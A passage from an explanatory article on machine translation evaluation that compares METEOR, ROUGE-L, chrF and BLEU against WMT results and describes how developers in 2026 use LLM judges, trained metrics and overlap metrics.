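WMT's organisers did not include METEOR or ROUGE-L among their baselines in 2024 or 2025, and listed neither among those planned for 2026. The last large comparisons of METEOR with human rankings date from when its developers were still releasing new versions, and the translation systems they covered were much weaker than today's. For LLM translations, the evidence comes from small studies such as the Galen study, which had too few translations (60) to rank the three metrics reliably.

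The metric most similar to METEOR in the recent contests was MEE4, in 2024. Like METEOR, it matches single words by spelling, word form and meaning. It combines the result with a modified BLEU score and a neural network's comparison of sentence meanings. Its final score was 0.609, against 0.608 for chrF and 0.589 for BLEU. This suggests that METEOR's kind of matching is not a great advantage in evaluating current systems.

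chrF's results suggest where METEOR might stand. Like METEOR, chrF gives partial credit for other forms of a word and, in its standard version, more weight to recall than to precision. It has ranked above BLEU in the two contests that report both. METEOR may therefore also do slightly better than BLEU in languages for which it has a stemmer or a paraphrase table. Its results would depend on the version, since some penalise differences in word order far more than others. ROUGE-L is harder to guess. It has no long n-grams that a single changed word can break, but it heavily penalises swapped clauses, which are probably more common in freer translations by LLMs.

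### What developers report in 2026

Until 2020, nearly every paper on machine translation reported BLEU, and most reported nothing else. Large developers have since moved to LLM judges. The main results in *Hy-MT3*, which cover more than a thousand language directions and over 30 systems, are all TransRubric and GEMBA scores. The paper uses human evaluation for video game translation, where a broken formatting tag can crash the program. Tencent's team say they need an automatic evaluation to guide model development. If they use TransRubric for that, its scores for later versions will be open to the same objection as COMET scores for systems tuned to COMET.

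Some developers still prefer trained metrics. Gowda (2026) of Microsoft compressed a Gemma model for a WMT task and chose MetricX-24 as the main measure, with CometKiwi as a cross-check, because of the human comparisons from WMT 2024. One version of the system generates four translations and keeps the one that has the highest score from Cometoid, another automatic metric. Evaluating with a different metric reduces the risk of rewarding the system for its selection method, although metrics trained on similar data may share the same faults.

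Overlap metrics remain common in academic work. Kim and colleagues included chrF and BERTScore in their study of faulty references because researchers still use both widely to compare systems. Recent studies often report an overlap metric with a trained one, as in the Galen study, or with both a trained metric and an LLM judge, as in the tests of audience instructions. BLEU is also useful for studying contaminated training data, because a sudden jump in word-for-word matches is one sign that a model has memorised the test set.
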